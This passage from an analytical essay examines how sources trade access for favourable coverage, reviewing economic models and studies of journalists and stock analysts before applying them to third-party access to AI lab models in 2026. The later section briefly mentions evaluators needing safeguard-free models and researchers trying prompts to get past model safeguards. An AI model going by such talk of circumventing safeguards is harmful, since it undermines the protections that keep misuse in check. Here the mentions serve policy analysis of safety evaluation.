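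But the study found no change in the newswire's tone, coverage or language about either group of companies. A portfolio built to exploit the weaker reaction earned abnormal returns, so investors appear to have been too suspicious. An outlet can apparently lose credibility without having softened anything, and by the same logic it could soften a good deal and keep its credibility if nobody suspected it. The case concerns ownership rather than access, and investors lose money when they misjudge a source, which may make them more alert than voters. (Whether readers of reports on AI models are this alert matters for how far the condition would restrain an AI lab.)

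Sources have a reason to seek out reporters known for being tough, because voters will believe them when they report good news. A reporter with a reputation for independence may therefore still trade favourable coverage for access. But the need to protect that reputation limits how much the reporter can do for the source, since each suppressed story that comes to light makes the next favourable one less useful to the source.

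### Competition among outlets

Eraslan and Özertürk's model has only one journalist, so it doesn't show whether competition would lead one outlet to print what another suppresses. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, found that when readers want only accurate information, neither a single newspaper nor two competing ones slant the news, and competition only lowers their price. When readers prefer news that confirms what they believe, competition doesn't remove the slant and may increase it. But the newspapers in that model receive their information whatever they print. In Eraslan and Özertürk's model, the politician can stop supplying the journalist, so she suppresses bad news even though citizens want only information.

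In ProMarket, Arseniy Samsonov uses his own model to argue that competition among outlets can make pro-government bias worse. He treats exclusive information as a bribe that a government gives to friendly media. The audience consists of loyalists, who accept a pro-government slant in exchange for exclusive news, and dissidents, who prefer critical outlets. A president needs only a few friendly outlets, so he can let many compete to be the friendliest. The losing outlets split the dissident audience.

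Suppose loyalists and dissidents each make up half the audience, and the one outlet that gets the president's information attracts all the loyalists. If there are two outlets, the other attracts all the dissidents and would gain no audience by taking its rival's place. If there are six, the five without access split the dissidents and have 10% of the audience each, so any of them could reach 50% by becoming the president's favourite. The more outlets there are, the more bias each will accept to win his favour.

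The bias here is open, whereas in Eraslan and Özertürk's model the journalist has to hide it. Samsonov's example is Trump's preference for Sean Hannity of Fox News, whose sympathies were well known. Such an outlet can keep its loyal audience without persuading anyone else that it is impartial. The source probably gains something different too, since a report that everyone expects to be favourable will do more to keep supporters than to win over doubters.

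Samsonov notes that 45% of Americans saw "a great deal of bias" in the news in 2017, up from 25% in 1989, when they had fewer outlets to choose from. The increase fits his model, but American politics and media changed in many other ways over those years. He acknowledges that his conclusion rests on anecdotes and game theory, and says empirical studies should come before any policy recommendation.

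Samsonov also models a politician's choice between social media platforms, where the platform can have the bargaining power. A politician who dislikes a large platform's rules can move to a smaller one, but most of his audience may stay behind. Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's former president, urged his supporters to follow him to Telegram. He had about 2.5 million followers there and 15 million on Facebook. In the model, a politician will accept the rules of a platform far more popular than its competitors. For the same reason, a newspaper may be able to print criticism and keep its access if it reaches readers the politician can't reach otherwise.

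### Private information and spin in business news

The economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales argued in 2003 that business reporters with good contacts receive some private information from executives and give their companies positive spin in exchange. Reporters want this information and can't easily get it elsewhere. Nobody has to agree to the exchange explicitly, because a reporter may feel obliged to return the favour.

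Mullainathan and Shleifer cite a 2002 paper by Dyck and Zingales among works arguing that competition makes the media more accurate. That argument can be reconciled with the trading of favourable coverage for access, because outlets competing for readers who want accuracy also compete for the inside information that makes a story worth reading.

A reporter's contacts could therefore make his stories more reliable, because he knows more, if investors reward accuracy, or more favourable if the contacts come with an obligation. Under the threshold formula, this favourable slant should be greatest at companies where few other people could tell him the same things.

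In *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks*, Guosong Xu compared the two predictions using newspaper coverage of mergers and acquisitions from 1997 to 2016. Reporters with ties to an acquiring company's management used fewer negative words about it and were more likely to quote its executives. Their stories also contained less accurate language, which is hard to explain if the contacts mainly gave them better information. Dyck and Zingales's exchange would produce this combination of more quotations and less criticism. But Xu counted shared schools and social media connections as ties, as well as working relationships, and a reporter may go easy on an old classmate without wanting anything in return.

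Companies also need coverage from reporters. *A Theory of Financial Media* models a manager who can manipulate a company announcement to raise the share price, and a journalist who decides whether to report it. The journalist is less likely to report the announcement the more heavily it is manipulated, so the manager manipulates it less to get coverage. This gives the journalist some power over the company. That power is probably greatest over small companies that struggle to get noticed, and weakest over large ones whose announcements every outlet will cover anyway.

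### What the models leave out

Eraslan and Özertürk's strategic journalist cares only about the size of her audience, but many reporters would be ashamed to suppress an important story, and some would publish it whatever the consequences for themselves. In the first illustration, if shame at suppressing the story lowers the reporter's payoff by 20, he publishes when the story brings him 25 or more, rather than 45 or more. Pride can have the opposite effect, because a reporter who enjoys being known as someone the president calls will value access for more than the stories it yields, which raises V.

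In the models, one politician also controls all the information. Real governments and companies are full of people who disagree, and some of them will talk to a reporter because their rivals won't. Knight Ridder's reporters found lower-ranking officials who doubted the case for war while the most senior ones were pressing it. A critical story can also bring in new sources, since people with a complaint may look for a reporter who has shown he will publish one. If the new sources are as good as the one he lost, he is no worse off for having published the story.

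Everyone in Eraslan and Özertürk's model also knows the odds and reasons correctly from them. A real reporter has to guess q, the risk of losing access, from a few refusals he happened to hear about, and the dramatic ones are easiest to remember. Suppose the true risk is 0.1 but he believes it is 0.5. He will suppress every story worth between 9 and 45 to him, although publishing would have been worth the risk. The source may not know this is happening. If Jay Rosen is right that experienced beat reporters no longer consider printing backstage talk, some of them may be following an estimate they inherited from older colleagues and never checked.

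A reporter in that position won't discover the mistake through his own work, because he never publishes the stories that would test it. He would have to find out what happened to reporters who did publish such stories.

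## Evidence that critics lose access and that coverage softens

Whether sources punish critics is a separate question from whether reporters soften their work to avoid punishment. A critic who loses access may carry on exactly as before. A reporter may also hold back a story for fear of punishment, even though the source would have tolerated it.

### Chief executives and their critics

Westphal and Deephouse (2011), in *Avoiding Bad Press*, used large surveys to study relations between chief executives and journalists. They found that chief executives whose companies reported poor earnings tried to ingratiate themselves with reporters, who then wrote more favourably. When a reporter wrote negatively, chief executives retaliated by limiting or cutting off contact, which deterred other reporters from criticising the company.

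The deterrence result is the most useful one here because it concerns reporters who kept their access. A reporter whom a company has cut off may write differently simply because he knows less. That explanation doesn't apply to reporters who only heard about the cutoff, since they still have the same sources.

Westphal, Park and colleagues (2012) used the same two measures in *Helping Other CEOs Avoid Bad Press*, a study of large and mid-sized American public companies from 1999 to 2007. Their estimates therefore give some idea of the size of these effects. They surveyed up to three journalists around each company's earnings announcement, and about 42% replied. Three coders then counted the negative statements each journalist published about the company's leadership, and the average was 2.4. The analysis covered 13,545 observations, each pairing a journalist with a company.

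When a company's earnings had fallen short of forecasts, journalists whom its chief executive courted more heavily made about 6% fewer negative statements. Journalists who were more aware that others had been unable to reach him made about 3% fewer. Both figures are for an increase of one standard deviation in courting or awareness, which is roughly the typical difference between a journalist and the average. The 3% reduction, from a base of 2.4 statements, is less than a tenth of one statement.

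These percentages come from the usual conversion of the study's coefficients and are best treated as rough. For the main variable, the paper's reported drop in negative statements is 74%, but the same conversion gives about 10%. The results therefore show the direction of the effects more clearly than their size.

Westphal and his colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that reporters get access because they are already friendly. They controlled for what each journalist had written about the company over the previous two years, any friendship with the chief executive, and what other journalists were writing at the time. The courting result still has a problem, because a chief executive will probably court the reporters he expects to respond. Selection is less of a problem for the deterrence result, but reporters who hear about a colleague's troubles may also be the ones closest to the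 company.

The 2012 study mainly examined another way of influencing reporters. After a company reported disappointing earnings, chief executives of other companies often told journalists that the company's leadership was sound or that the industry was to blame. Journalists who heard this wrote fewer negative statements. The chief executives' own opinions of the company's leadership did not predict whether they offered this support, but 92% of the journalists asked about it considered it only slightly self-serving or not self-serving at all. Contact with executives can therefore soften coverage by persuading a reporter who has no fear of losing access. A study that finds milder coverage from well-connected reporters needs a way to distinguish persuasion from that fear.

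Punishment can also come from people the reporter never criticised. Shani and Westphal (2016) found in *Persona Non Grata?* that chief executives distanced themselves from journalists who had written negatively about the leaders of other companies. They were especially likely to distance themselves if they were friends with the criticised executive, resembled him demographically or identified with him as a fellow member of the corporate elite. A reporter could therefore lose several sources over one critical story, which raises the amount at stake in the threshold formula.

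The reporter's own behaviour doesn't easily explain this pattern. A reporter who dislikes big business might stop calling chief executives, but that wouldn't explain why the criticised man's friends became more distant than executives who didn't know him.

Shani and Westphal also found that this distancing strongly influenced the tone of the journalists' later reporting on all the companies they covered, but it is less clear whether the tone became milder. Xu summarises their work as finding more negative coverage of companies connected to the one criticised. Reporters could plausibly become harsher once they have lost most of the access they might have protected. The study is better evidence that executives punish critics than that the punishment softens coverage.

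Many business reporters rely on access that companies could withdraw. Call and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists for a 2022 paper. According to CXO Advisory's summary, 63% said they were very likely to use private contacts with management when covering a company, while 49% said the same of the annual and quarterly reports that companies file with regulators. Xu cites the survey as showing that journalists often face backlash from companies after unfavourable stories. But backlash can include an angry call to an editor, so the finding doesn't establish how often companies cut reporters off.

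### Two newspapers, one merger

Xu's study of merger coverage measures softening more directly, by comparing what different reporters wrote about the same deal. He took 651 deals that both the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times had covered, for a total of 1,302 articles, and calculated the share of negative words in each article. When only one of the two reporters had a tie to the acquiring company, the quality of the deal could not explain the difference in negative wording between their articles.

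The most important tie in Xu's data is a working relationship, which he counted when the reporter had written at least two stories specifically about the acquirer in the previous 12 months. About 27% of the articles met this test, and they contained 37% fewer negative words than others about the same deal. Only about 1.4% of the words in merger news are negative, so a 600-word article would have roughly five negative words instead of eight. Articles had 20% fewer negative words when the reporter had attended the same university as the chief executive, and 59% fewer when the two followed each other on Twitter. Xu warns against drawing strong conclusions from these last two ties because both were so uncommon.

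The result held when Xu compared reporters with their own usual tone, so it isn't explained by generally positive reporters having more contacts. It also appeared in 378 articles about accounting fraud, where a working relationship was associated with about 16% fewer negative words. For comparison, Xu cites an earlier estimate that a company's spending $200,000 a month on advertising in a national newspaper reduces the same measure by 36%.

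But a reporter may write often about one company because he already thinks well of it. Xu therefore looked for cases in which a company's only connected reporter left for a more senior job at another outlet within six months before a merger. The timing of these moves shouldn't depend on the merger, so the company loses its connected reporter somewhat as if by chance. He found only ten such departures, in a sample of 320 articles.

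With this method, the working relationship reduced negative words by 13% to 23%, depending on what else Xu controlled for, compared with 36% in the simpler comparison of the same articles. Xu describes the magnitudes as close, but the new estimates are between a third and nearly two-thirds smaller. Some softening remains, and some of the original difference may have come from companies and sympathetic reporters finding each other, though ten departures are too few to show how much.

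Share prices suggest that the connected reporters' stories were less accurate rather than better informed. When the Wall Street Journal published one, the acquirer's shares rose about 1.6 percentage points more over two days than those of companies covered by unconnected reporters. That extra gain disappeared within 40 trading days, but it should have lasted if the reporter had passed on something true that others had missed.

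This evidence doesn't show whether connected reporters soften their coverage to keep access or because they like the company's managers. When a connected reporter leaves, the company loses the benefit of both motives, so even a perfect version of the promotion test couldn't distinguish them. Some reporters may also have been protecting a future employer more than a source. Among 555 journalists, those with ties to a company were about 17 percentage points more likely than the others to later take a job in an industry they had been connected to.

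### Governments that exclude reporters

Governments sometimes say why they shut out a news organisation, which removes much of the doubt about the cause. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies stories to outlets around the world, kept using the old name while acknowledging the new one. In February the White House began excluding AP journalists from the Oval Office and Air Force One, and officials said the agency's wording was the reason.

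The AP kept its wording and sued. In April 2025 federal district judge Trevor McFadden ordered the White House to stop excluding the agency over its viewpoint. In June an appeals panel voted 2–1 to suspend most of his order, which let the White House choose whom to admit to small spaces such as the Oval Office during the appeal. The appeal was still pending in late 2026.

The AP remained critical after the White House punished it with a ban, but other reporters may have softened their coverage. Zeke Miller, the AP's chief White House correspondent, testified in March 2025 that some journalists had begun asking Trump softer questions since the ban. He was well placed to notice, but he was also testifying for the AP in its own lawsuit. A count of softer questions before and after the ban would be much better evidence.

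In September 2026 the White House went further and barred CNN, the cable channel MS NOW and Politico from its grounds. Within a week a judge ordered it to let them back in, finding that the abrupt ban had probably violated their right to due process, meaning fair procedures before the government takes something away (Law360, *White House Must Restore Press Passes To CNN, Others*). On 13 October he ruled that, at least until the case goes to trial, Trump may not ban news organisations from the White House because he dislikes their coverage (Folkenflik 2026, *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House — for now*).

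A court order protects only the access it covers. *Testing the Legal Limits of Press Access* (Schroeder, 2026) describes how the administration restricted pool coverage on trips outside Washington after the judge restored the three outlets' access. (A press pool is a small group of journalists who cover an event on behalf of the rest.) The constitutional rights in these cases also bind only the government, so a chief executive can stop returning a reporter's calls without violating them.

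In October 2025 the Pentagon told all reporters with press passes to accept new rules or hand in their passes. Under the rules, a reporter could lose the pass for seeking information that officials had not approved for release. At least 30 news organisations, including Fox News, gave up their passes rather than agree. The New York Times sued that December. Judge Paul Friedman ruled in its favour in March 2026, finding that the rules violated the Constitution, and the Pentagon said it would appeal.

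The mass refusal is a good counterexample to the idea that reporters will accept almost anything to keep access. The rules were public and identical for everyone, so outlets could refuse together. A reporter loses less by giving up access when nearly all of his competitors do the same, because few are left who could use theirs to beat him to a story. Reporters usually lack this protection in decisions about a single story, such as whether to drop a paragraph, because they decide alone and their competitors don't know they faced the choice.

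The Pentagon then gave passes to a new group of mostly conservative outlets that had accepted its terms. Coverage from inside the building could therefore become friendlier even if no reporter changed how they wrote. Anyone who compared the average tone of Pentagon reporters before and after the rules would mistake this replacement for softening. Xu avoids that mistake by comparing each reporter's tone with that reporter's usual tone, and a study of Pentagon coverage would need a similar comparison.

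Refusals to talk are much more common than bans. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *No Comment* (2026) surveyed 201 journalism professionals early in 2026, and 76% said that a politician, official or organisation had refused to speak to them in the past three years. Among current reporters, it was nine in ten. The institute recruited partly through its own networks and alumni, so the sample may not represent the profession. A refusal is also not always a punishment, because officials turn down even friendly reporters when they have nothing to gain from an interview.

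The same project surveyed 1,021 members of the public about how they view sources who refuse to comment. When they see "no comment" in a story, 39% think the source is hiding something, but 20% trust the story less. About half said it is at least sometimes acceptable for a politician to refuse questions from an outlet he considers strongly biased. A politician who shuns critics will therefore look worse to some of the public, though less so if he can persuade people that the critics are biased.

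### What analysts gain from a favourable recommendation

Stock analysts at brokerage firms offer a better test than reporters, because analysts forecast companies' earnings and the companies later report the actual figures. A reporter's tone has no correct answer to check it against. Analysts also publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell a stock. Before 2000, an American company could legally give its preferred analysts a good deal of information before telling the public.

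Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto used these records in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (2006) to test whether companies rewarded analysts for good recommendations. They couldn't observe private conversations, so they looked for the effect of those conversations on the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. In an invented example, two analysts have both been missing a company's earnings by five cents a share. One then tells clients to buy the stock and the other tells them to sell. If the first now misses by three cents and the second still misses by five, the company may have begun helping the first.

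Chen and Matsumoto found that analysts who issued more favourable recommendations improved their forecast accuracy more, relative to peers following the same company, than analysts who issued less favourable ones. Comparing analysts who follow the same company accounts for the fact that some companies are much easier to forecast than others. Measuring the change in each analyst's relative accuracy, rather than its level, addresses the possibility that good forecasters also tend to write favourable recommendations.

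Chen and Matsumoto found the advantage before a ban on private disclosure took effect in 2000 but not afterwards, which suggests that it came from information the company provided. If analysts had gained it by working harder on stocks they had just told clients to buy, the ban should have made little difference.

Their study shows that friendly analysts received help from companies, but not that they were friendly in order to get it, because an analyst who sincerely liked a company would have received the same help. Jennifer Francis and Donna Philbrick had tested for softening in *Analysts' Decisions as Products of a Multi-Task Environment* (1993), using analysts at Value Line, a research firm where analysts forecast earnings but did not set the rankings of which stocks investors should prefer. The analysts' forecasts were more optimistic for stocks with poor rankings than for stocks with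 good ones. Francis and Philbrick interpreted this as an attempt to repair relations with managers whom the ranking had annoyed.

Value Line did no investment banking, so its analysts weren't trying to win banking business, a common explanation for optimism on Wall Street. But poorly ranked companies were often doing badly, and the analysts' forecasts for them may have been too optimistic simply because the analysts were slow to recognise how badly.

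Managers can want optimistic forecasts that flatter the company early in the year, then pessimistic ones just before it announces its earnings, so that the target is easy to beat. Bin Ke and Yong Yu found in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management and Survival* (2006) that analysts who switched from optimism to pessimism in this way made more accurate forecasts and were less likely to lose their jobs. The link was stronger where earnings were hard to predict, which is where help from the company would be most useful.

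A researcher who looked only for excessive praise would have missed half of this pattern, because the late forecasts were a favour even though they were too low.

### Regulation FD

Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) took effect on 23 October 2000. The US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote it to stop companies from giving important information to selected analysts and investors first. A company that deliberately gives them such information must release it to the public at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must release the information to the public promptly.

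When the commission adopted the rule, it wrote that analysts might feel pressure to report favourably to keep receiving private information, and it cited reports that companies had excluded critical analysts from calls and meetings. The rule doesn't cover what companies tell journalists, so an executive may still give a reporter an exclusive.

**Favoured analysts.** The best evidence of the rule's effect comes from *Sell-Side School Ties* (2010), by Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy. They studied analysts who had attended the same university as a senior officer of a company they covered. Before the rule, these analysts' stock recommendations outperformed those of analysts without such ties by 9.36% a year. Afterwards the difference was nearly zero. In Britain, which made no such change to its disclosure rules at the time, analysts with school ties kept a large advantage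 throughout.

The British comparison helps separate the rule's effect from other changes in American markets after October 2000. Technology shares collapsed, the economy went into recession and stock exchanges changed how they quoted prices. Those events could have erased the advantage of well-connected analysts even without the rule. But many of them also affected Britain, where well-connected analysts kept their advantage.

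School ties gave analysts better information, while the connected reporters in Xu's study wrote stories that briefly moved share prices in the wrong direction. One reason may be that an analyst's mistakes become public when the company reports its earnings, and his clients lose money on them. A reporter who describes a merger too favorably may never face a similar test.

In *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD* (2004), Andreas Gintschel and Stanimir Markov found that share prices moved 28% less in response to analysts' reports after the rule than before it. This is consistent with analysts losing private information, but it doesn't show which analysts had been receiving it as a reward.

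**Optimism.** If analysts had been optimistic mainly to keep access, their optimism should have fallen once Regulation FD left companies with less to give them. The evidence is mixed. In *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (2003), Frank Heflin, K. R. Subramanyam and Yuan Zhang found no reliable change in the average bias or accuracy of forecasts. In *International Diversification and Forecast Optimism* (2008), Don Herrmann, Ole-Kristian Hope and Wayne Thomas found that analysts had been especially optimistic about companies with large foreign operations, which are harder to forecast, and that this extra optimism shrank after the rule. Both results could be right if only the analysts who most needed help from companies had been flattering them to get it.

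Recommendations changed much more, but probably for reasons other than Regulation FD. Brad Barber and colleagues reported in *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (2006) that buy recommendations fell from 74% of the total in mid-2000 to 42% in June 2003. By then share prices had crashed, and new rules from 2002 had forced brokerages to separate analysts from investment bankers and to publish how many of their recommendations were positive.

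**The amount of information.** Heflin and his colleagues found that companies made substantially more voluntary public statements about future earnings after the rule, although its critics had predicted that companies would become afraid to say anything. Warren Bailey and colleagues also found more voluntary disclosure in *Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information* (2003), but only about the current quarter. Analysts disagreed more in their forecasts than before, which suggests that longer-term guidance had become harder to get.

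Isabel Wang's *Private Earnings Guidance and Its Implications for Disclosure Regulation* (2007) followed companies that seemed to have been guiding analysts privately. After Regulation Fair Disclosure, some replaced the private guidance with public guidance, and others stopped giving any. The regulation allowed both because it required companies to treat analysts equally, not to give guidance.

The rule hurt small companies most. Anup Agrawal, Sahiba Chadha and Mark Chen found in *Who Is Afraid of Reg FD?* (2006) that forecasts became less accurate after the rule, particularly for smaller firms. In *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (2007), Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira found that small firms lost analyst coverage and had to pay more to raise money. The drop in accuracy conflicts with the early finding that accuracy did not change. The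 studies covered different periods and groups of companies, and an average across all companies can hide losses among small ones.

**Access that remained.** The rule closed the most valuable channel, but companies kept smaller ways to favour friendly analysts. Anyone may listen to the conference calls that companies hold after announcing earnings, but managers decide who gets to ask questions. William Mayew found in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls* (2008) that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to get a turn. Everyone hears the answer, but the analyst who asks can choose a question that helps their own research.

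### How well each finding identifies cause

The table ranks the evidence by how well it rules out other explanations. Findings near the top have a fairly clear cause, even if they cover only one case or part of the process.

| Rank | Evidence | What it identifies | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The White House's exclusion of the AP | An official punished an outlet for its wording | One case, with no measure of how common such punishment is |
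| 2 | Cohen and colleagues on school ties | Private contact gave analysts information until a rule stopped it | Britain is the only comparison, and softening was not the subject |
| 3 | Chen and Matsumoto on recommendations | Companies helped analysts who favoured them | Other market changes came soon after the rule |
| 4 | Xu on merger coverage | Reporters with company ties wrote less negatively | Ten departures, and several possible motives |
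| 5 | Shani and Westphal on distancing | Executives shunned critics of their friends | Nobody assigned critics or friendships at random |
| 6 | Westphal and Deephouse on retaliation | Reporters held back after others lost contact | Reporters who hear of retaliation may differ from those who don't |
| 7 | Surveys of backlash and refusals | Journalists often meet resistance | Refusal and punishment are hard to tell apart |

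The evidence that sources reward friends and punish critics is stronger than the evidence that observers soften in response. The top three rows all concern what sources did. Xu has the best evidence of softer coverage, but we can't tell from his design whether a reporter feared losing access, liked the people he wrote about or hoped to work for them. Westphal and Deephouse come closest to isolating the fear of losing access, but their design is weaker and the effect looks small. Like most of this work, the studies of embedded reporters are limited because the people with access weren't chosen at random.

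A small average effect could still matter. Most stories put no access at risk, so a reporter who suppresses one important finding a year would barely change a count of negative words. Such counts also miss stories that never ran, where softening would do the most harm.

A more direct test would give reporters equal contact with a source and vary only the source's power to end it. A company could give two randomly chosen groups of reporters the same interviews for a year, and guarantee one group a second year whatever they wrote. Both groups would get to know the managers equally well, so if the group without the guarantee published milder stories, the most likely reason would be fear of losing access.

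## What outsiders need from AI labs and who decides whether they get it

An AI lab's power over outsiders depends largely on what they could use instead of what the lab provides. If a chief executive stops returning a reporter's calls, the reporter can ask other people, but an evaluator has no substitute for an unreleased model that a lab withholds. Most of what outsiders want from labs falls somewhere between these two cases.

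### Kinds of access and their substitutes

Outsiders can replace some kinds of access by paying or waiting. For other kinds, the nearest substitute is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

| Access | Who needs it most | What they can't do without it | Substitutes | How a lab can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models before release | Third-party evaluators, companies that defend networks | Find dangers before the public gets the model | Testing after release | Not offering the next model |
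| Models with fewer safeguards | Evaluators of dangerous abilities, security researchers | Measure what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | Prompts that defeat the safeguards, open-weight models | Returning the account to the standard version |
| Raw reasoning text and model internals | Researchers who study how models work | See how a particular closed model reached an answer | Open-weight models | Closing the interface |
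| Compute credits | Academics and small nonprofits | Run experiments they can't afford | Grants, paid use, open-weight models | Ending the programme or suspending the account |
| Confidential documents | Evaluators, journalists | Check claims that rest on unpublished evidence | Leaks, documents the law requires labs to publish | Refusing the next document |
| Briefings and invitations | Journalists, reviewers, policy researchers | Question staff and hear plans early | Guests who talk, public announcements | Leaving a name off the list |

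Early access is hard to replace because its value comes from testing a model before release. After release, any customer can test the model, but anyone who wants to misuse it has access too.

Evaluators who measure dangerous abilities also need the model without its usual safeguards. If it refuses to help with a cyberattack, they learn that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could have done. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without these safeguards for METR's June evaluation. Apollo, another evaluator, had no comparable version of Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to a comment under *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from about the end of June 2026. Researchers can try to get past the safeguards with a clever prompt, but they may lose their accounts for it. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbids "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited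 safety testing".

Researchers need to do more than send a model questions to study how it works. One commenter on the forum post listed fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples), access to its internals, and the ability to write the opening of its reply. Researchers may also want the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer, some of which labs keep hidden. Labs have sometimes readily shared versions that few people want. One commenter recalled that around 2023, outsiders could get the base version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI trained it to be a useful assistant, by sending a Slack message. Labs are much less willing to share "helpful-only" models, which they have trained to be useful but have not trained to refuse requests.

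Much safety research needs no special access to AI labs' systems. Outside researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program, which funds and mentors them for four months, mainly use open-source models and interfaces that any customer can pay for. More than 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. But fellows choose projects that suit those tools, so their success doesn't show that other researchers could manage without special access.

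The damage from losing access also depends on the kind of access. A lab can't take back a document that someone has read or an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. But it can switch off a model on its own servers halfway through a study, and then the researcher can't even repeat the earlier experiments.

### Restricted release in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to organisations it had chosen for a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that others had spent the next two months lobbying to get in. By then Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI was also vetting security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards.

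The Glasswing partners were mostly technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The forum post's author had expected weak security to be the main thing keeping safety researchers out, but concluded that even perfect security would not have got them in. Anthropic seems to have chosen partners for the systems they protect rather than for their opinion of the company, which is some evidence against gatekeeping.

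In June President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) adds that developers and the government are to choose those partners together and that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

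The labs had less choice about who could use their models that month. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered the stronger Mythos 5 to its existing partners, then took both offline within days to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June the government allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

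In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding who could use the newest models, which the labs had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied this and said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. By then Anthropic had negotiated the return of its blocked models. The denial fits the text of the executive order but is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. A lab that has had to withdraw two models has good reason to ask officials before it releases another, even if the law doesn't require it to.

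The White House finished the framework in August and showed it only to companies it had invited to meetings. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that researchers and policymakers outside the process would have to guess at the details. People briefed at the meetings soon leaked some details to Axios, whose *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models and that nobody had made clear who would count as a trusted partner. Because the framework doesn't cover open-weight models, researchers can still use them as a substitute for closed ones, and neither a lab nor the White House can take away a model they have already downloaded.

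In September a coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies had read it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still secret on 10 September. That month The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

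Anthropic has since made its own rules for security work much clearer. Its *Cyber Verification Program* has, since 6 October, offered three levels of access to Mythos and other recent models with looser cyber safeguards. An individual with a paid account can apply for the lowest level, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Only organisations can get the two higher levels, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top one. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes a similar scheme that Google launched in September for defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies.

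An outsider may therefore have to satisfy a lab, the government or both, depending on the model. This weakens the second condition for capture by a lab, because a lab has less to trade if officials can overrule it. But it also gives outsiders a reason to avoid offending the administration, which has already shut out news organisations over their coverage. An evaluator who is refused a model may never learn who made the decision. The reported criteria in 2026 were infrastructure and nationality, not what applicants had published, but people who don't know the criteria may overestimate the risk of criticism.

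### The argument that outsiders will fall behind

*Model access for third-parties* argues that outsiders could soon lose far more by waiting for models than they do now. Outsiders here are evaluators, safety researchers, grantmakers and others outside the labs who are trying to make AI go well. The paper measures the loss in "uplift", which is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. It takes projected uplift for software research from an AI Futures forecasting model and estimates what outsiders would get if their models were three or six months behind.

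| Date in the forecast | Uplift for insiders | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | about 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

In June 2028, insiders work 1.4 times as fast as outsiders who are three months behind. By May 2029, they work about 20 times as fast as outsiders who are three months behind and nearly 190 times as fast as those who are six months behind. The author concludes that closing the gap might do more good than making outside organisations ten times larger.

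The lag stays the same length, so the gap widens only because the forecast has uplift growing faster than exponentially. If uplift doubled every six months, a three-month lag would always put outsiders behind by a factor of 1.4. The author also expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders do more policy and conceptual work, where AI helps less than it does with software.

Another assumption is that labs will hold back their best models, or release them late. A commenter asked how labs could keep their revenue growing if they stopped releasing better models. The author replied that they might sell existing models more widely or find other sources of income, but gave only about a 10% chance that no later generation would be widely available. Anthropic has since released newer models. Outsiders still can't tell how long the lag is, because they can't see what a lab is running internally.

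The argument also treats a lab's employees as a single group with full access. Under the White House framework, labs would limit their employees' access during the government's review. One commenter thought it plausible that the leading company would limit its best models to a shrinking share of its staff. The commenter saw this as another reason to push for outside access, and added that safety researchers at every other company would be outsiders too.

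Finally, outsiders would have to be able to pay. The author thinks philanthropists could fund billions of dollars' worth of AI use if labs charged no markup. That is a big condition, because a lab short of computing power would have to turn away customers who pay full price.

### Using a model and studying one

The author is mainly concerned with outsiders who use models to speed up their own research. Someone who uses GPT-5.6 Sol to write code, for example, can switch to a competitor's model and lose only the difference in quality, whereas someone who studies GPT-5.6 Sol needs access to that model. The difference in quality is V in the threshold formula, the value of access per period. It stays small while several labs are close together, but it would grow quickly if one lab pulled ahead and the forecast above were right.

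Most people who use a model as a tool, such as a chemist who analyses data with Claude, don't write about the lab that made it, so they have no criticism to soften. The people at risk of softening their criticism are those who do both, such as a safety researcher who relies on Claude to help write a critique of Anthropic. Losing access to Claude would slow all of that researcher's work, whereas an evaluator who loses one lab's models can still test another's.

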